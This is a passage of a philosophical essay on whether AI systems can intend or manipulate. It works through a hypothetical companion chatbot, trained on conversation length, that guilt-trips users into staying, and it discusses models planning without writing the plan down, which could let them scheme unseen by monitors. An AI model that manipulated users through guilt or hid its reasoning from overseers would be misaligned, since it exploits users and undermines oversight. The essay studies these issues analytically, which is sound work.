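Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can have intended an outcome only if a chain of arrows in the diagram runs from its decision, through that outcome, to its utility. No arrow leads from the user's later sadness to the agent's utility, so the agent cannot have intended the sadness.

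### The farewell case in numbers

Suppose a user stays with probability 0.4 after a reproach from the chatbot and 0.1 after a plain goodbye (the numbers are invented). The chatbot scores 1 if she stays, and it gets an extra 0.05 for brevity if it sends the plain goodbye. On average, the reproach scores 0.40 and the plain goodbye scores 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15, so the chatbot sends the reproach. The table shows what the plain goodbye would score if one factor were set to the value it would have after a reproach.

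| Held fixed | Plain goodbye | Reproach | Did the chatbot intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.15 | 0.40 | |
| Whether she stays | 0.45 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Her later sadness | 0.15 | 0.40 | No |
| Her guilt, if reproaches work only through guilt | 0.45 | 0.40 | Yes |

If its words had no effect on whether the user stayed, the chatbot would do better to say goodbye politely and collect the bonus, so it intended the reproach to make the user stay. If its words had no effect on the user's sadness, it would still prefer the reproach, so the sadness was a side effect. That could change if the company scored a whole week's use and sad users came back more often, because making users sad would then raise the score.

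The exact definition gives a narrower answer about staying than the table does. Imagine 1,000 users, and assume that a reproach never drives away anyone who would have stayed after a plain goodbye. Then 100 users stay whatever the chatbot writes, 300 stay only if it reproaches them, and 600 leave either way. Holding staying fixed changes the result only for the 300. Since *W* can't contain anything unnecessary, the chatbot intended staying only in their case, and the other 100 are like the viewers who fall asleep. (Strictly, fixing it for 250 of the 300 is enough to bring the plain goodbye up to 0.40. But any of the 300 could be among those 250, so the definition covers them all.)

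A transcript does not show which group a user belongs to. If she stayed after a reproach, she has a three in four chance of being one of the 300. So even someone who knew exactly how the chatbot worked might not be able to tell her whether it had intentionally kept her that evening.

The table's last row matters most for her complaint, which was about guilt. Ward and colleagues treat the diagram as the agent's own picture of the world, and the numbers would be the same whether or not that picture includes guilt. If the chatbot's picture includes guilt as the link between its message and her staying, then it intended to make her feel guilty. It intended only that she stay if the picture just connects certain words with longer conversations.

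### Foreseen harm and the criminal law

Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, starts from criminal law instead. An agent directly intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, could observe or infer the result, foresaw that its action could cause the result, and aimed to bring it about. The result doesn't have to be likely. An assassin who shoots from so far away that he expects to miss, but hits, still intended to kill. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner note that people tend to say "hopes" rather than "intends" when success depends on chance, as with a lottery ticket. The assassin example suggests that this reflects how people talk, and that the chatbot could still intend to keep her with a 0.4 chance of success.

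Ashton also allows for an implicit aim, which an agent has if it could have done something it expected to be less likely to cause the result. This is meant to cover people who fire a loaded gun at someone's head and then deny that they aimed to cause harm. But read literally, it turns almost any avoidable and foreseen side effect into a directly intended result. If the chatbot foresaw that a reproach was more likely than a plain goodbye to make the user sad later, it directly intended her sadness. That seems wrong, and it leaves few cases for the separate category that criminal law has for such effects.

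That category is oblique intent, which covers side effects that the agent regards as almost certain. The standard example is someone who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance but does not want to kill the passengers. In *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), Ashton adds it to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's model. A side effect counts if its probability is above some threshold, given either the action alone or the action together with its intended outcome. The second option matters if the bomb has only a 1.5 per cent chance of going off, because the deaths are then unlikely given the action alone but almost certain if the bomber's plan succeeds.

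The same reasoning applies to the later sadness. Suppose that 95 per cent of the users who stay after a reproach are sad afterwards, nobody else is, and the threshold is 90 per cent. The chance that a reproach leads to sadness is only 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38, but it is 0.95 if the user stays. So if the chatbot's own estimates were like these, it obliquely intended her sadness.

Ward and colleagues say that they define only direct intent, so the two results don't contradict each other. But a tester who used their definition alone would miss any harm that a system could foresee but did not aim to cause. For a chatbot scored on conversation length, that could include most of the harm it does.

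### Testing systems from the outside

These calculations require knowing what a system is trying to maximise and what it expects its actions to cause. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that this information is often hard to get for language models. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a second definition based on behaviour. A tester guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system then acts differently. If it does, the system intended that outcome.

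They prove that the two definitions agree if the system always does what is best for it, however its surroundings change, and switches to another policy only when it gains from the switch. They think GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, comes close enough to meeting these conditions for the test to be useful, but concede that it is unclear how far language models meet them.

Their first application is to CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs to the right, avoids obstacles and collects a coin. Other researchers had trained a program on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of the character, the program ignored it and ran on to the end. Ward and colleagues conclude that it had not intended to get the coin. Another program, trained with coins in many different places, went for the coin wherever it was, and they conclude that this one did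 intend to get it. Before the coin was moved, the first program would also have looked as if it wanted the coin.

The result is not fully conclusive, because a full test would have to check every combination of outcomes, which Ward and colleagues say is not feasible. They showed that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself for running to the end, but it could still have been one of several reasons.

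Ward and colleagues tested GPT-4 by adding a sentence to the conversation indicating that an outcome was already secured. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to get emergency help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 told him to take the aspirin. They take this change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to make him seek help.

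They also told GPT-4 to get a user to say "banana", and it steered a conversation about breakfast towards a long yellow fruit. When the user mentioned bananas first, it just agreed that a banana was a good choice. When he mentioned apples instead, it kept steering him towards bananas, so getting him to say "apple" was not its aim.

A third test went wrong. GPT-4 translated instructions for making C-4, an explosive, from French, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. By the behavioural definition, GPT-4 had therefore intended to teach him to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised what the instructions were for until he named the explosive, or that the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. They think GPT-4 may have intended to teach him if the second explanation is right, but not if the first is.

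The C-4 case shows a general problem with testing language models this way. In CoinRun, the researchers could move the coin without changing anything else. In a conversation, the tester secures an outcome by adding a sentence, and its wording can change the reply for other reasons. The sentence about the ambulance, for example, could have changed the reply by making the conversation resemble texts in which someone gives first aid. Ward and colleagues print one exchange for each condition and call these demonstrations. To rule out such explanations, a tester would need to try many different wordings and compare them with some irrelevant sentences.

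For the companion chatbot, it also matters whether the tester changes the training or what the finished chatbot is told. If the company retrained it in a world where users always stayed as long as they would after a reproach, it would learn the plain goodbye, which would score 0.45 against 0.40 for the reproach. But this shows only that the training responds to what keeps people talking. To find out whether the finished chatbot aims to keep users talking, the tester has to tell it that the user is staying and see whether it drops the reproach.

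### Plans inside a language model

Ashton quotes an English trial judge who told a jury that they could not "take the top of a man's head off" to see his intention. Researchers can do something like this with a language model, and so far they have mostly looked for plans. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues gave Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku a line of verse that ended in "grab it". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) explains that a model could improvise the next line word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end, or it could choose the rhyme in advance and write towards it. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model already represented "rabbit" and "habit" before it began the new line. When they altered the representation, the model changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

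*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) explains why altering a program's internal state matters. If a program prints 0, 2, 4, 6, a researcher could probably predict later numbers from its internal state, even though the program is not planning them. The paper therefore says that a model plans a word only if an internal representation of that word causes the model both to produce it later and to choose earlier words that lead up to it. Such a representation guides what the model writes, as a shopper's list guides what he buys, rather than recording it as the detective's list does.

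Hanna and Ameisen tested five models from the Qwen-3 family, which range from 0.6 to 14 billion weights. One task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "a" or "an" before it gets to "accountant". The smallest models always wrote "a", while the largest usually wrote "an" where it was needed. When Hanna and Ameisen switched off the parts of the model that represented "accountant", "an" became less likely. When they made those parts five times as active in cases where a model had failed, "an" became much more likely.

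For longer plans, the results are mixed. Hanna and Ameisen found that the larger Qwen models completed a rhyming couplet more than half the time but did not shape the line to fit the rhyme. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) finds that information about the coming rhyme is concentrated at the end of the first line. At the line break itself, the effect was clear only in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models. By Hanna and Ameisen's standard, finding this information doesn't show that a model uses it.

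Planning a word is also very different from intending to influence a person. The word "rabbit" is part of the model's own text, whereas the user's staying happens outside it. To find the intention in the chatbot, researchers would have to identify a representation of her staying, suppress it and see whether the reproaches stopped. They would also need to rule out that the reproaches stopped only because the topic had been removed. Hanna and Ameisen note that the features involved in planning seem to represent the word whether or not the model is planning it. So finding an active feature for guilt would not show that the chatbot was trying to cause guilt.

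### What the model writes about its reasons

Many models can write out their reasoning before they reply, and reading it looks like an easier way to find out what they intend. In another version of the banana test, Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and asked it to write down its internal reasoning. GPT-4 wrote that it needed to get the user to say "monkey" first. Its behaviour matched that plan, as it hinted at a fruit that monkeys like and moved on to bananas once the user had said "monkey".

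But the written plan is also model output, so it needs checking like any other behaviour. A model may write a reason that played no part in its reply, as people sometimes do when they explain themselves afterwards. It may also plan without writing anything down. Hanna and Ameisen warn that such planning could let a model scheme without alerting the people who monitor it, and the "accountant" experiment shows a very small unwritten plan.

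Training could make the problem worse. Suppose the company penalised the companion for writing "she feels guilty when I mention being alone" in its notes, but still scored it on conversation length. The companion might stop writing the sentence but keep reproaching the user. A better test than reading the notes would be to delete the sentence, let the model continue and see whether it still reproached her. If the reproach often disappeared, the sentence was probably part of the cause. If the model reproached her every time, the sentence may have been only commentary, or the model may have had the same plan in a form nobody could read.

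### Does the test find too many intentions, or the wrong kind?

Like Dennett's intentional stance, the behavioural definition can apply to very simple things. GPT-4 gave both its answers about aspirin with the same weights. If answering a different message differently still counts as a change in behaviour, then a thermostat also changes its behaviour when it turns off the heating because someone has lit a fire. Its behaviour depends on whether the room is already warm, so by this test it intends the room to be warm. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition covers "a very broad range of systems" and say it fits better the more a system behaves like a rational agent.

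More varied tests would help separate the cases. If someone rewired the heating so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would leave it running as the room got colder. A system that aimed at warmth and could detect the problem would turn it off. A tester could test the companion in a similar way by playing a user who leaves immediately whenever it makes her feel guilty. If it kept reproaching her, it would probably have learned only a habit.

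Commitment is harder to test for. Many philosophers think that someone who intends to do something has settled on it and will not reconsider without a reason. In an appendix to the longer version of *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), Ward and colleagues argue that their definition captures this because choosing a policy commits an agent to its later decisions. But a student who is committed to finishing her degree can be tempted by a job offer and turn it down, while a program with a fixed policy has no temptation to resist. Their definition covers the aim with which an agent acts, which they distinguish from an intention for the future. That may be enough for the farewell case, since the user is complaining about one message, not a long campaign.

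The definition also does not require a system to understand guilt in order to intend to make a person feel guilty. "Guilt" in the diagram could be a label for whatever makes users hesitate. Someone might object to this, but people can use feelings that they hardly understand. A con man who has never felt guilty can set out to make a widow feel guilty, because he has learned what guilty people do. He does know that she is a real person, though. Ward and colleagues' tests do not check whether GPT-4 knows that a user is real, since it could have steered a fictional user towards bananas in the same way.

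## Does manipulation between people require an intention?

Philosophers disagree about which intention a person must have to manipulate someone, and a few think none is required. For example, a man who makes his guest feel guilty about leaving may intend for her to stay, to stay out of guilt, to feel guiltier than she should, or not to notice what he is doing.

A manipulator doesn't need to wish anyone harm. In the French film *Amélie*, a shy young woman secretly sets out to make people happy. She convinces a widow that the husband who abandoned her had wanted to come back before he died. *On Leaving Well Enough Alone*, a philosophical paper about well-meant manipulation, calls her behaviour "creepy rather than cute". But Amélie intends to change what the widow believes, so her case doesn't show that people can manipulate without any intention.

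The way surgeons describe risk gives one reason to think that manipulation requires some intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90 per cent of patients survive than if they hear that 10 per cent die. Suppose one surgeon always says "90 per cent survive" because her textbook put it that way, while another says it because he wants his patients to agree to the operation. The words affect the patients in the same way, but most people would suspect only the second surgeon of manipulation.

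Some defenders of such framing argue that it can't be manipulative because a surgeon has to state the figure one way or the other. The encyclopedia gives the counterexample of a crowded subway train. Passengers can't avoid bumping into one another, but this doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. The example shows that an intention can make an unavoidable kind of influence wrong, but not that an intention is part of what "manipulation" means.

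The theories are easier to compare if the influencer's words stay the same and only his state of mind changes. Barnhill's *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper* describes a father, Mike, whose daughter Janice has booked a trip to Brazil. He thinks she should save her money, but instead of telling her this, he spends the weekend saying that he and her mother will be sick with fear, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. In Barnhill's 2014 version, the trip is to New York. Mike really does think the city is too dangerous, and he thinks Janice ought to feel extremely guilty for worrying her parents.

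### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum set one of the most demanding standards for manipulation. They define it as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting a weakness in how she makes them. An influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. The surgeon who picks his statistic for its effect meets this standard, because his patients are unlikely to notice that the wording influenced them.

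Mike's influence may not be covert in either version, since Janice could know exactly what he is doing and feel guilty anyway. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, adds the case of Zaire, an expert in online marketing who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as she approaches thirty. She knows how the targeting works and tries to ignore it, but she begins to doubt her decision not to have children. If Zaire is manipulated, then manipulation doesn't have to be covert.

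Perhaps only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden. The encyclopedia describes two such theories, but points out that a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone isn't hiding anything. In the farewell case, the influence is also partly visible, since the user can read the reproach on her screen but can't see that training on conversation length made it likely.

Klenk also objects that the covert theory makes manipulation depend on how alert the target is, when it should depend on what the manipulator does. Suppose a car salesman tells a buyer to imagine what the buyer's colleagues would think if they saw him in that car. If the buyer notices what the salesman is doing, the influence isn't hidden, so on that theory the salesman hasn't manipulated him. This objection is weaker than the case of Zaire, because "manipulate" may work like "persuade", and a salesman hasn't persuaded a buyer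 who remains unmoved, however hard he tried.

Rejecting the covert theory does not remove the requirement of an intention. Klenk himself doubts that covertly influencing someone by accident counts as manipulation.

### Leading someone astray

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares the manipulator to someone adjusting levers, which are the target's beliefs, desires and emotions. Each lever has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true and relevant, for example, and emotions should draw a person's attention to what matters most in her situation. Someone acts manipulatively if he tries to move a lever away from the setting he himself thinks is ideal for the target, whether or not he hides anything.

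An attempt is enough, so Mike acts manipulatively even if Janice ignores him and goes. But whether he acts manipulatively also depends on what he thinks she ought to feel. When the trip is to Brazil, Barnhill supposes that he regards the guilt he causes as excessive, which makes him a manipulator. When the trip is to New York, he thinks Janice is right to feel extremely guilty, so he is moving her guilt towards the level he considers ideal. Noggle calls this kind of influence "non-rational counselling". In his own example, a person describes starving children in vivid detail so that a listener will feel as sad as the speaker thinks she should.

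Barnhill and Klenk both count the New York version as manipulation, and another example shows why. Suppose the members of a sect tell a doubter that her leaving would break everyone's heart, and they sincerely believe that she should feel ashamed. Their leader tells her the same thing but privately thinks her doubts are reasonable. On Noggle's theory, only the leader is manipulating her. The difference may well affect how much we blame them, but it seems odd to say that the members aren't manipulating her at all just because they accept the sect's view of what she should feel.

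Other philosophers therefore judge the target's state by what is actually appropriate, not by what the influencer thinks is appropriate. According to the encyclopedia, Jason Hanna is one of them, though he still requires the influencer to use non-rational means intentionally. To manipulate her on such a view, the members have to intend to influence her by shame, but they don't have to know that the shame is undeserved.

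One of Noggle's examples helps show the problem with dropping the requirement of an intention. Students of the psychologist B. F. Skinner supposedly agreed to pay attention to him only when he took a step towards the door, and before long he was lecturing from the hallway. Suppose instead that the students had no such agreement, and each looked up whenever he moved towards the door because they hoped the class was over. Skinner, who liked their attention, would still have ended up in the hallway. Noggle's theory implies that these students didn't manipulate him, because none of them attempted to change anything about him, and that seems right.

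### Wanting a result and not caring how

Some people influence others without any view about what those others should believe or feel. Dunstan (2023), in *Manipulation and Influence*, describes a television preacher who has warned for ten years that the world could end any day, while selling emergency rations and shelters on the same programme. Under Noggle's theory, she is manipulating her viewers if she knows the warnings are false, but may not be if she believes them. She may, however, never have cared whether they were true. Dunstan develops Noggle's theory to include "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for what people say without caring whether it is true.

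The American philosopher Marcia Baron thinks manipulation requires a similar indifference. In a passage that the encyclopedia quotes, she describes the manipulator's state of mind as "a combination of intent and recklessness". He aims to get someone to do what he wants and is reckless about how. He has too little concern for the other person as someone who makes her own decisions, but he doesn't have to intend to manipulate her or to make her reason badly.

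Baron's theory handles the two versions of Mike better than Noggle's does. In both, he wants Janice to cancel and may be willing to say whatever gets her to do it. His sincere belief that she should feel guilty doesn't clear him of manipulation if he would have pressed just as hard without it. Under Baron's theory, the surgeon who copied her textbook didn't manipulate anyone, assuming she wasn't trying to get anyone to agree to surgery.

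Baron's view is harder to apply to thoughtless people. In criminal law, recklessness usually means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. For example, a salesman might read from a script that works by making customers ashamed of their old kitchens. He wants them to buy, but it has never occurred to him that the script works through shame. If recklessness requires awareness of a risk, he isn't reckless, so on her view he isn't a manipulator, although whoever wrote the script may be. Baron might prefer a looser sense of "recklessness", since she also holds that a manipulator can be unaware of his own intent.

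### Motives that the manipulator doesn't notice

The philosopher Kate Manne argues that much manipulation is unwitting. In her example, which the encyclopedia retells, Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who pay her less attention than she thinks they should. The presents seem to be an attempt to make the relatives feel guilty, even though Joan has no conscious intention of doing so.

Even someone who thinks manipulation must be conscious will find it hard to deny that Joan is manipulative if her giving follows a pattern. One could test her as Ward and colleagues test programs, by seeing what she does once the outcome is secured. Suppose her presents become modest as soon as a nephew starts phoning every Sunday, and lavish again when he stops. The best explanation is that she gives them to get attention, whatever she tells herself.

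The test is less informative about guilt. Joan might give the presents to get attention without knowing, even unconsciously, that they work by making people feel guilty. She would then lack the intention Manne's description suggests, but could still be a manipulator in Baron's sense, because she wants something from her relatives and is careless about how she gets it.

According to the encyclopedia, Manne goes further and says that people can behave manipulatively even when they consciously intend not to. For example, a mother may have resolved never to make her son feel guilty, as her own mother did to her. When he cancels a visit, she says, "Don't worry about me, I'm used to it." If part of her wanted him to feel bad, she manipulated him despite her sincere resolution not to. If she was only repeating what her own mother used to say, with no purpose of her own, it is doubtful that she manipulated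 him, although he may feel just as guilty.

Manne's cases show that a manipulator can be unaware of her aim, but not that she can manipulate without one. *On Leaving Well Enough Alone* similarly treats manipulative behaviour as always intentional, while denying that intentional behaviour must be deliberate or transparent to the person herself. Joan's hidden motive still explains what she does, so her case doesn't support the claim that a chatbot can manipulate without any intention.

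### Carelessness about reasons

Klenk defines manipulative action by something the manipulator fails to care about. In slightly simplified form, someone acts manipulatively if and only if:

- he aims for another person to do, think or feel something, and uses some method to bring this about; and
- he disregards whether the method reveals to her any reasons she has for doing, thinking or feeling it.

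A manipulator in this sense would have used the same method even if it had revealed no reasons to the other person. He doesn't have to be conscious of this indifference, and he may care about that person's good. A parent who bribes a child to brush her teeth knows there are good reasons to brush, but the bribe doesn't reveal them to the child, and the parent doesn't mind.

Klenk applies the definition to Headspace, a meditation app that sends its users reminders called "Mindful Moments". He asks whether the designers would have chosen these messages if they had revealed no reasons for being mindful. If they would have, because they only wanted people to use the app more, the messages are manipulative. (Klenk's text attaches this conclusion to the answer "no", which doesn't fit his definition and is probably a slip.)

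The definition explains why the young salesman seems manipulative. He aims to sell kitchens, and he doesn't care whether customers learn anything from the script about why they might need one. But the definition doesn't clearly support what Klenk says about Mike. When the trip is to New York, the parents' fear is real, and Janice might count it as a reason to stay at home. If Mike mentioned the fear because he wanted her to take it into account, and would otherwise have said something else, he wasn't careless in Klenk's sense, however guilty she felt.

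Klenk's definition also includes a lot of harmless behaviour. A woman who shouts "Stop!" at a child stepping into the road wants him to stop, and she would shout even if it told him nothing about the approaching car. By Klenk's definition, she manipulates him. Klenk accepts that much of what parents and sellers do is manipulative, but replies that manipulation isn't wrong in itself. This is consistent, but it changes what it means to complain of manipulation. When Janice says that her father manipulated her, she thinks she is accusing him of doing something wrong, but on Klenk's theory she would still have to explain why it was wrong.

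Klenk's theory is the least demanding so far, but it still has a mental element, because the manipulator must aim at a result. Carelessness alone wouldn't be enough. In the version where Skinner's students never agreed on anything, they didn't care whether he saw any reason to lecture from the hallway, but they weren't trying to get him there, so they wouldn't count as manipulating him.

### Theories that start from the target

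Other theories define manipulation by how it affects the target. Barnhill's is a revision of Noggle's. Her workshop draft defines manipulation as *intentionally* influencing someone directly so that her beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of *the manipulator's* ideals, in ways that are typically against her interests or are likely to be in this situation. The published definition, as the encyclopedia quotes it, omits both italicised phrases, so it is an influence-centred account, one that doesn't mention the manipulator's state of mind.

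Barnhill's condition about interests addresses a problem in Noggle's theory. Suppose an adviser tells a president that starting a war would get him re-elected, and the president agrees to start one. His desires now fall far short of any decent ideal, but the adviser seems to have informed him rather than manipulated him. Barnhill says this is because putting one's own interests first, however selfish, typically serves those interests, whereas feeling excessive guilt typically doesn't. The word "typically" matters because manipulation can also benefit people. In another of her examples, a nurse manipulates a stubborn patient by flirting with him to get him to take his heart medicine, even though the medicine is good for him.

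One of Barnhill's pairs of cases can be explained without referring to intention. Someone selling her house bakes cookies before an open day because the smell will make visitors keener to buy. A bakery puts fresh cookies by an open window for a similar reason. Only the house seller manipulates anyone, because the smell of cookies is a good reason to buy a cookie but a poor reason to buy a house. Both sellers intend to attract buyers with the smell, but they differ in how it affects the buyers' reasons.

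But suppose the house seller bakes the cookies because she is hungry and has forgotten that visitors are coming. The smell has the same effect on them. According to the published definition, if she counts as influencing them directly, she has manipulated them without knowing it. That is hard to believe, and the word "intentionally" would presumably have prevented this kind of result. A defender of the definition could say that the visitors were under a manipulative influence although she didn't manipulate them, but then an influence could be manipulative without being something a manipulator does.

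The American philosopher Allen Wood is willing to separate manipulation from intention. He thinks of manipulation as influence that gets round or subverts people's rational choice, and he accepts that advertising and markets can manipulate people even when there is no manipulator. Klenk reports that Wood argues manipulative advertising often involves no deception, and that he finds this "more appalling than reassuring". According to the encyclopedia, Wood also wants words like "manipulation" to pick out objective facts that can then support a moral judgement. That doesn't count against requiring an intention, since what someone intended is also a fact.

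A market could exploit people without anyone planning it. Suppose the shops in a town arrange their shelves at random. Those that happen to put chocolate by the till earn more from tired customers, and the others gradually close. After ten years, every shop has chocolate by the till and people buy more of it than they want to, but no shopkeeper has ever thought about why. On Wood's view, it makes sense to say that the market manipulates these customers. According to Jongepier and Klenk in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, three of their contributors similarly hold that manipulation by online platforms built to maximise engagement can't be traced to any individual's intentions.

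Baron's account, by contrast, implies that a market can't manipulate anyone, because it doesn't aim to get people to do anything and so lacks the combination of intent and recklessness that she thinks manipulation requires. She can still explain most of what troubles Wood about advertising, because advertisers do want people to buy and may not care how their advertisements persuade them. She and Wood therefore disagree mainly about cases like the chocolate, in which nobody was trying to exploit the customers' tiredness.

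A defender of Wood might point out that circumstances can force people to do things, as when a storm forces a captain to throw his cargo overboard. But we mostly use "coerce" for what people do to one another, and it would be odd to say that the storm coerced him. "Manipulate" seems closer to "coerce" than to "force". If so, we can say that the arrangement of the shops exploits tired customers without saying that anything manipulates them.

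There are also cases in which only an intention could make the difference. The philosopher Joel Rudinow imagines a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward and pretends to a police officer that he is about to kill himself. The officer brings him in and asks a psychiatrist to admit him. She isn't fooled, but the hospital's rules require her to admit him. According to the encyclopedia, it is natural to say that he manipulated her as well as the officer. Suppose instead that the man hadn't pretended anything and the officer had simply misread him. The psychiatrist would see the same facts, follow the same rule and be just as annoyed, but nobody would have manipulated her.

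Influence-centred accounts can't easily explain this difference, because the psychiatrist's beliefs and reasoning are sound both times. Barnhill sets such cases aside as manipulation of a situation rather than of a person, and admits that she has no single theory of both. That is a reasonable way to limit a definition, but theories that require an intention have the advantage of explaining what the officer and the psychiatrist have in common, which is that both did what the man had planned.

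### Acts, people and targets

Part of the disagreement comes from using "manipulation" and its related forms for an act, a person's character and what happens to a target. *On Leaving Well Enough Alone* calls an act manipulative even if it fails, but says that Bob "manipulated" Jane only if he succeeded. Klenk, too, limits his definition to manipulative action and says that it doesn't cover what it is to be manipulated. He adds that most writers have concentrated on the action and rarely mention that the two might differ.

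There is a good case that manipulative acts require some intention. The two surgeons do the same thing to their patients but differ in what they are trying to do. The same is true of the house seller who bakes to attract buyers and the one who bakes because she is hungry. The intention can be unconscious, and it need not be to deceive, to harm or to make anyone reason badly.

A manipulative person doesn't have to plan each act. In an earlier paper, Baron treats manipulativeness as a vice, the habit of trying too hard, or in the wrong ways, to influence what others do. At the opposite extreme is someone who won't try to stop a drunken guest from driving home. The encyclopedia gives a counterexample to this account, a man who keeps offering his friend sound arguments after she has asked him to stop. He tries too hard but isn't manipulating her. The encyclopedia also mentions people with personality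 disorders for whom manipulation has become "an integral part of their interpersonal style", so it is uncertain how far they intend any particular act. We can recognise such a habit from years of behaviour without knowing what the person intended on a particular occasion.

The influencer's intention may not matter at all to whether a target made up her mind for good reasons. The visitors who offered too much for the house judged it badly because of how the smell affected them, whether or not the seller meant it to. But their bad judgement doesn't mean that anyone manipulated them, just as the psychiatrist's good judgement doesn't mean that nobody manipulated her.

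Shlomo Cohen takes these mixed results as a sign that manipulation has no strict definition. As the encyclopedia explains his view, to call an influence manipulation is to see it as operating a person like a mechanism. Several features make this comparison more apt, including an intention to influence her in that way, exploiting her weaknesses, and having effects she doesn't want. No single feature is necessary, so an influence without that intention could still be manipulation, though a less clear case of it.

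The table lists what each theory requires. The last column is for software with no intentions, conscious or unconscious, and excludes accounts that philosophers developed specifically for machines.

| Theory | What the influencer must have in mind | Could software without intentions meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum | An intention to influence the target covertly through a weakness in how she decides | No |
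| Noggle | An attempt to move her beliefs, desires or emotions away from what he thinks is ideal for her | No |
| Baron | An aim of getting her to do something, with recklessness about how | No |
| Manne | A motive for influencing her, which may be unconscious | No |
| Klenk | An aim of changing what she does, thinks or feels, without caring whether the method reveals her reasons | Only if a trained tendency counts as an aim |
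| Cohen | Nothing in particular, though an intention makes the case clearer | Yes, as a less clear case |
| Barnhill, published definition | Nothing, as long as the influence makes her fall short of ideals in ways typically or probably against her interests | Yes |
| Wood | Nothing, as long as the influence subverts her rational choice | Yes, even if the software isn't an agent |

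## Can a machine manipulate if it intends nothing?

Software could manipulate someone without intending anything under Barnhill's published definition and Wood's theory, because both depend only on how the software affects that person. But many other things affect people in the same ways. Pepp, Sterken and colleagues examined this problem in *Manipulative Machines* (2022), and their Cardiff University post illustrates it with a man called Daniel. He has been sober for three months and has recently left a destructive relationship built on drinking. At dinner with friends, he sees a stranger who looks very like his former partner, and suddenly he wants to get drunk. The stranger has changed what Daniel wants without engaging his reason, but nobody would say that the stranger manipulated him.

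A streak of mud can have a similar effect. Suppose Jane arrives at a job interview with mud on her cheek, and the interviewer trusts her less without noticing why. His opinion of her is now lower than it should be, which may be against his interests, since he needs to hire someone good. If such effects were enough for manipulation, Jane would have manipulated him, or perhaps the mud would have. Requiring an intention would exclude both cases, but it would also exclude any software that intends nothing.

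### The explanatory condition

Pepp and colleagues look for something that software can have and the stranger's face lacks. They propose that a feature or behaviour counts as manipulation only if:

- it tends to influence other people's behaviour in ways that bypass their rational decision-making; and
- this tendency is part of the explanation for why the feature or behaviour is there.

The second requirement is the explanatory condition. The stranger's face does not meet it, because the stranger would look the same however Daniel reacted. Jane's mud does not meet it either if it came from a van driving through a puddle. Mud would meet the condition if a beggar smeared it on his face every morning because passers-by then gave him more.

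In the post's main example, an engineer at Instagram builds an algorithm to show people videos and advertisements that already interest them. It measures interest by how long they watch and how often they click. After training, it shows extreme right-wing videos calling for insurrection, along with advertisements for guns, to Americans of every political outlook. Some viewers sympathise, while others are repelled but keep watching. The engineer did not foresee this. But the algorithm shows the videos partly because they get people to watch more than they would rationally have chosen to, so it meets both requirements, and Pepp and colleagues conclude that it manipulates people.

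That conclusion needs a stronger claim than the one they state. "Only if" makes the two requirements necessary, which is enough to exclude Daniel's stranger. To conclude that an algorithm does manipulate people, they also need the requirements to be sufficient, so a single case that meets both and still isn't manipulation would be a problem for their argument.

The best argument for the explanatory condition is that it gives the right results in cases where an intention seemed to make the difference. The effect on patients and buyers explains the words of the surgeon who wanted his patients to agree and the cookies of the house seller who wanted to attract buyers, but not the words of the textbook surgeon or the cookies of the hungry seller. An intention is one way in which an effect can explain a behaviour, and training is another. The examples may therefore show only that the effect must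 explain the behaviour, not that anyone must intend it.

Klenk takes a similar step in his Cardiff University post. When he shouts "Hold the door!", his aim of getting someone to hold it explains the shout. In microtargeting, where advertisers use personal data to choose a message for each small group, he thinks a function can provide the explanation instead of an aim.

### What an orchid does to a wasp

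Natural selection can also explain a feature by its effect. According to Hodder Education Magazines, the flower of the large tongue orchid looks to a male dupe wasp like a female of his species and gives off a chemical very similar to her sex pheromone. When he tries to mate with it, packets of pollen stick to his body, and he leaves some of the pollen on another flower that fools him. Lehtonen (2014) reports in *Sexual deception* that several hundred orchid species use the sexual behaviour of insects in this way. According to National Geographic's *Orchid Hacks*, such orchids may descend from ones that attracted insects with a false promise of food, until a mutation made the scent faintly attractive to males. Further mutations would then have improved the imitation.

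The orchid has no intentions, yet people say without hesitation that it deceives the wasp. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, offer a theory on which this is literally true. Their own examples include passion flowers with markings that look like butterfly eggs, which keep butterflies away. On their definition, something is deceptive if and only if:

- it has the function of misinforming someone or keeping information from them; and
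- it succeeds in doing so.

A thing's function is the effect that explains why it exists. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, because hearts exist because they pump blood. Natural selection can give something a function, and so can a person's intention, as when someone tells a lie. The definition separates deception from error. A monkey that gives an alarm call by mistake misinforms the other monkeys but doesn't deceive them, since alarm calls exist because of the times when there really was a predator.

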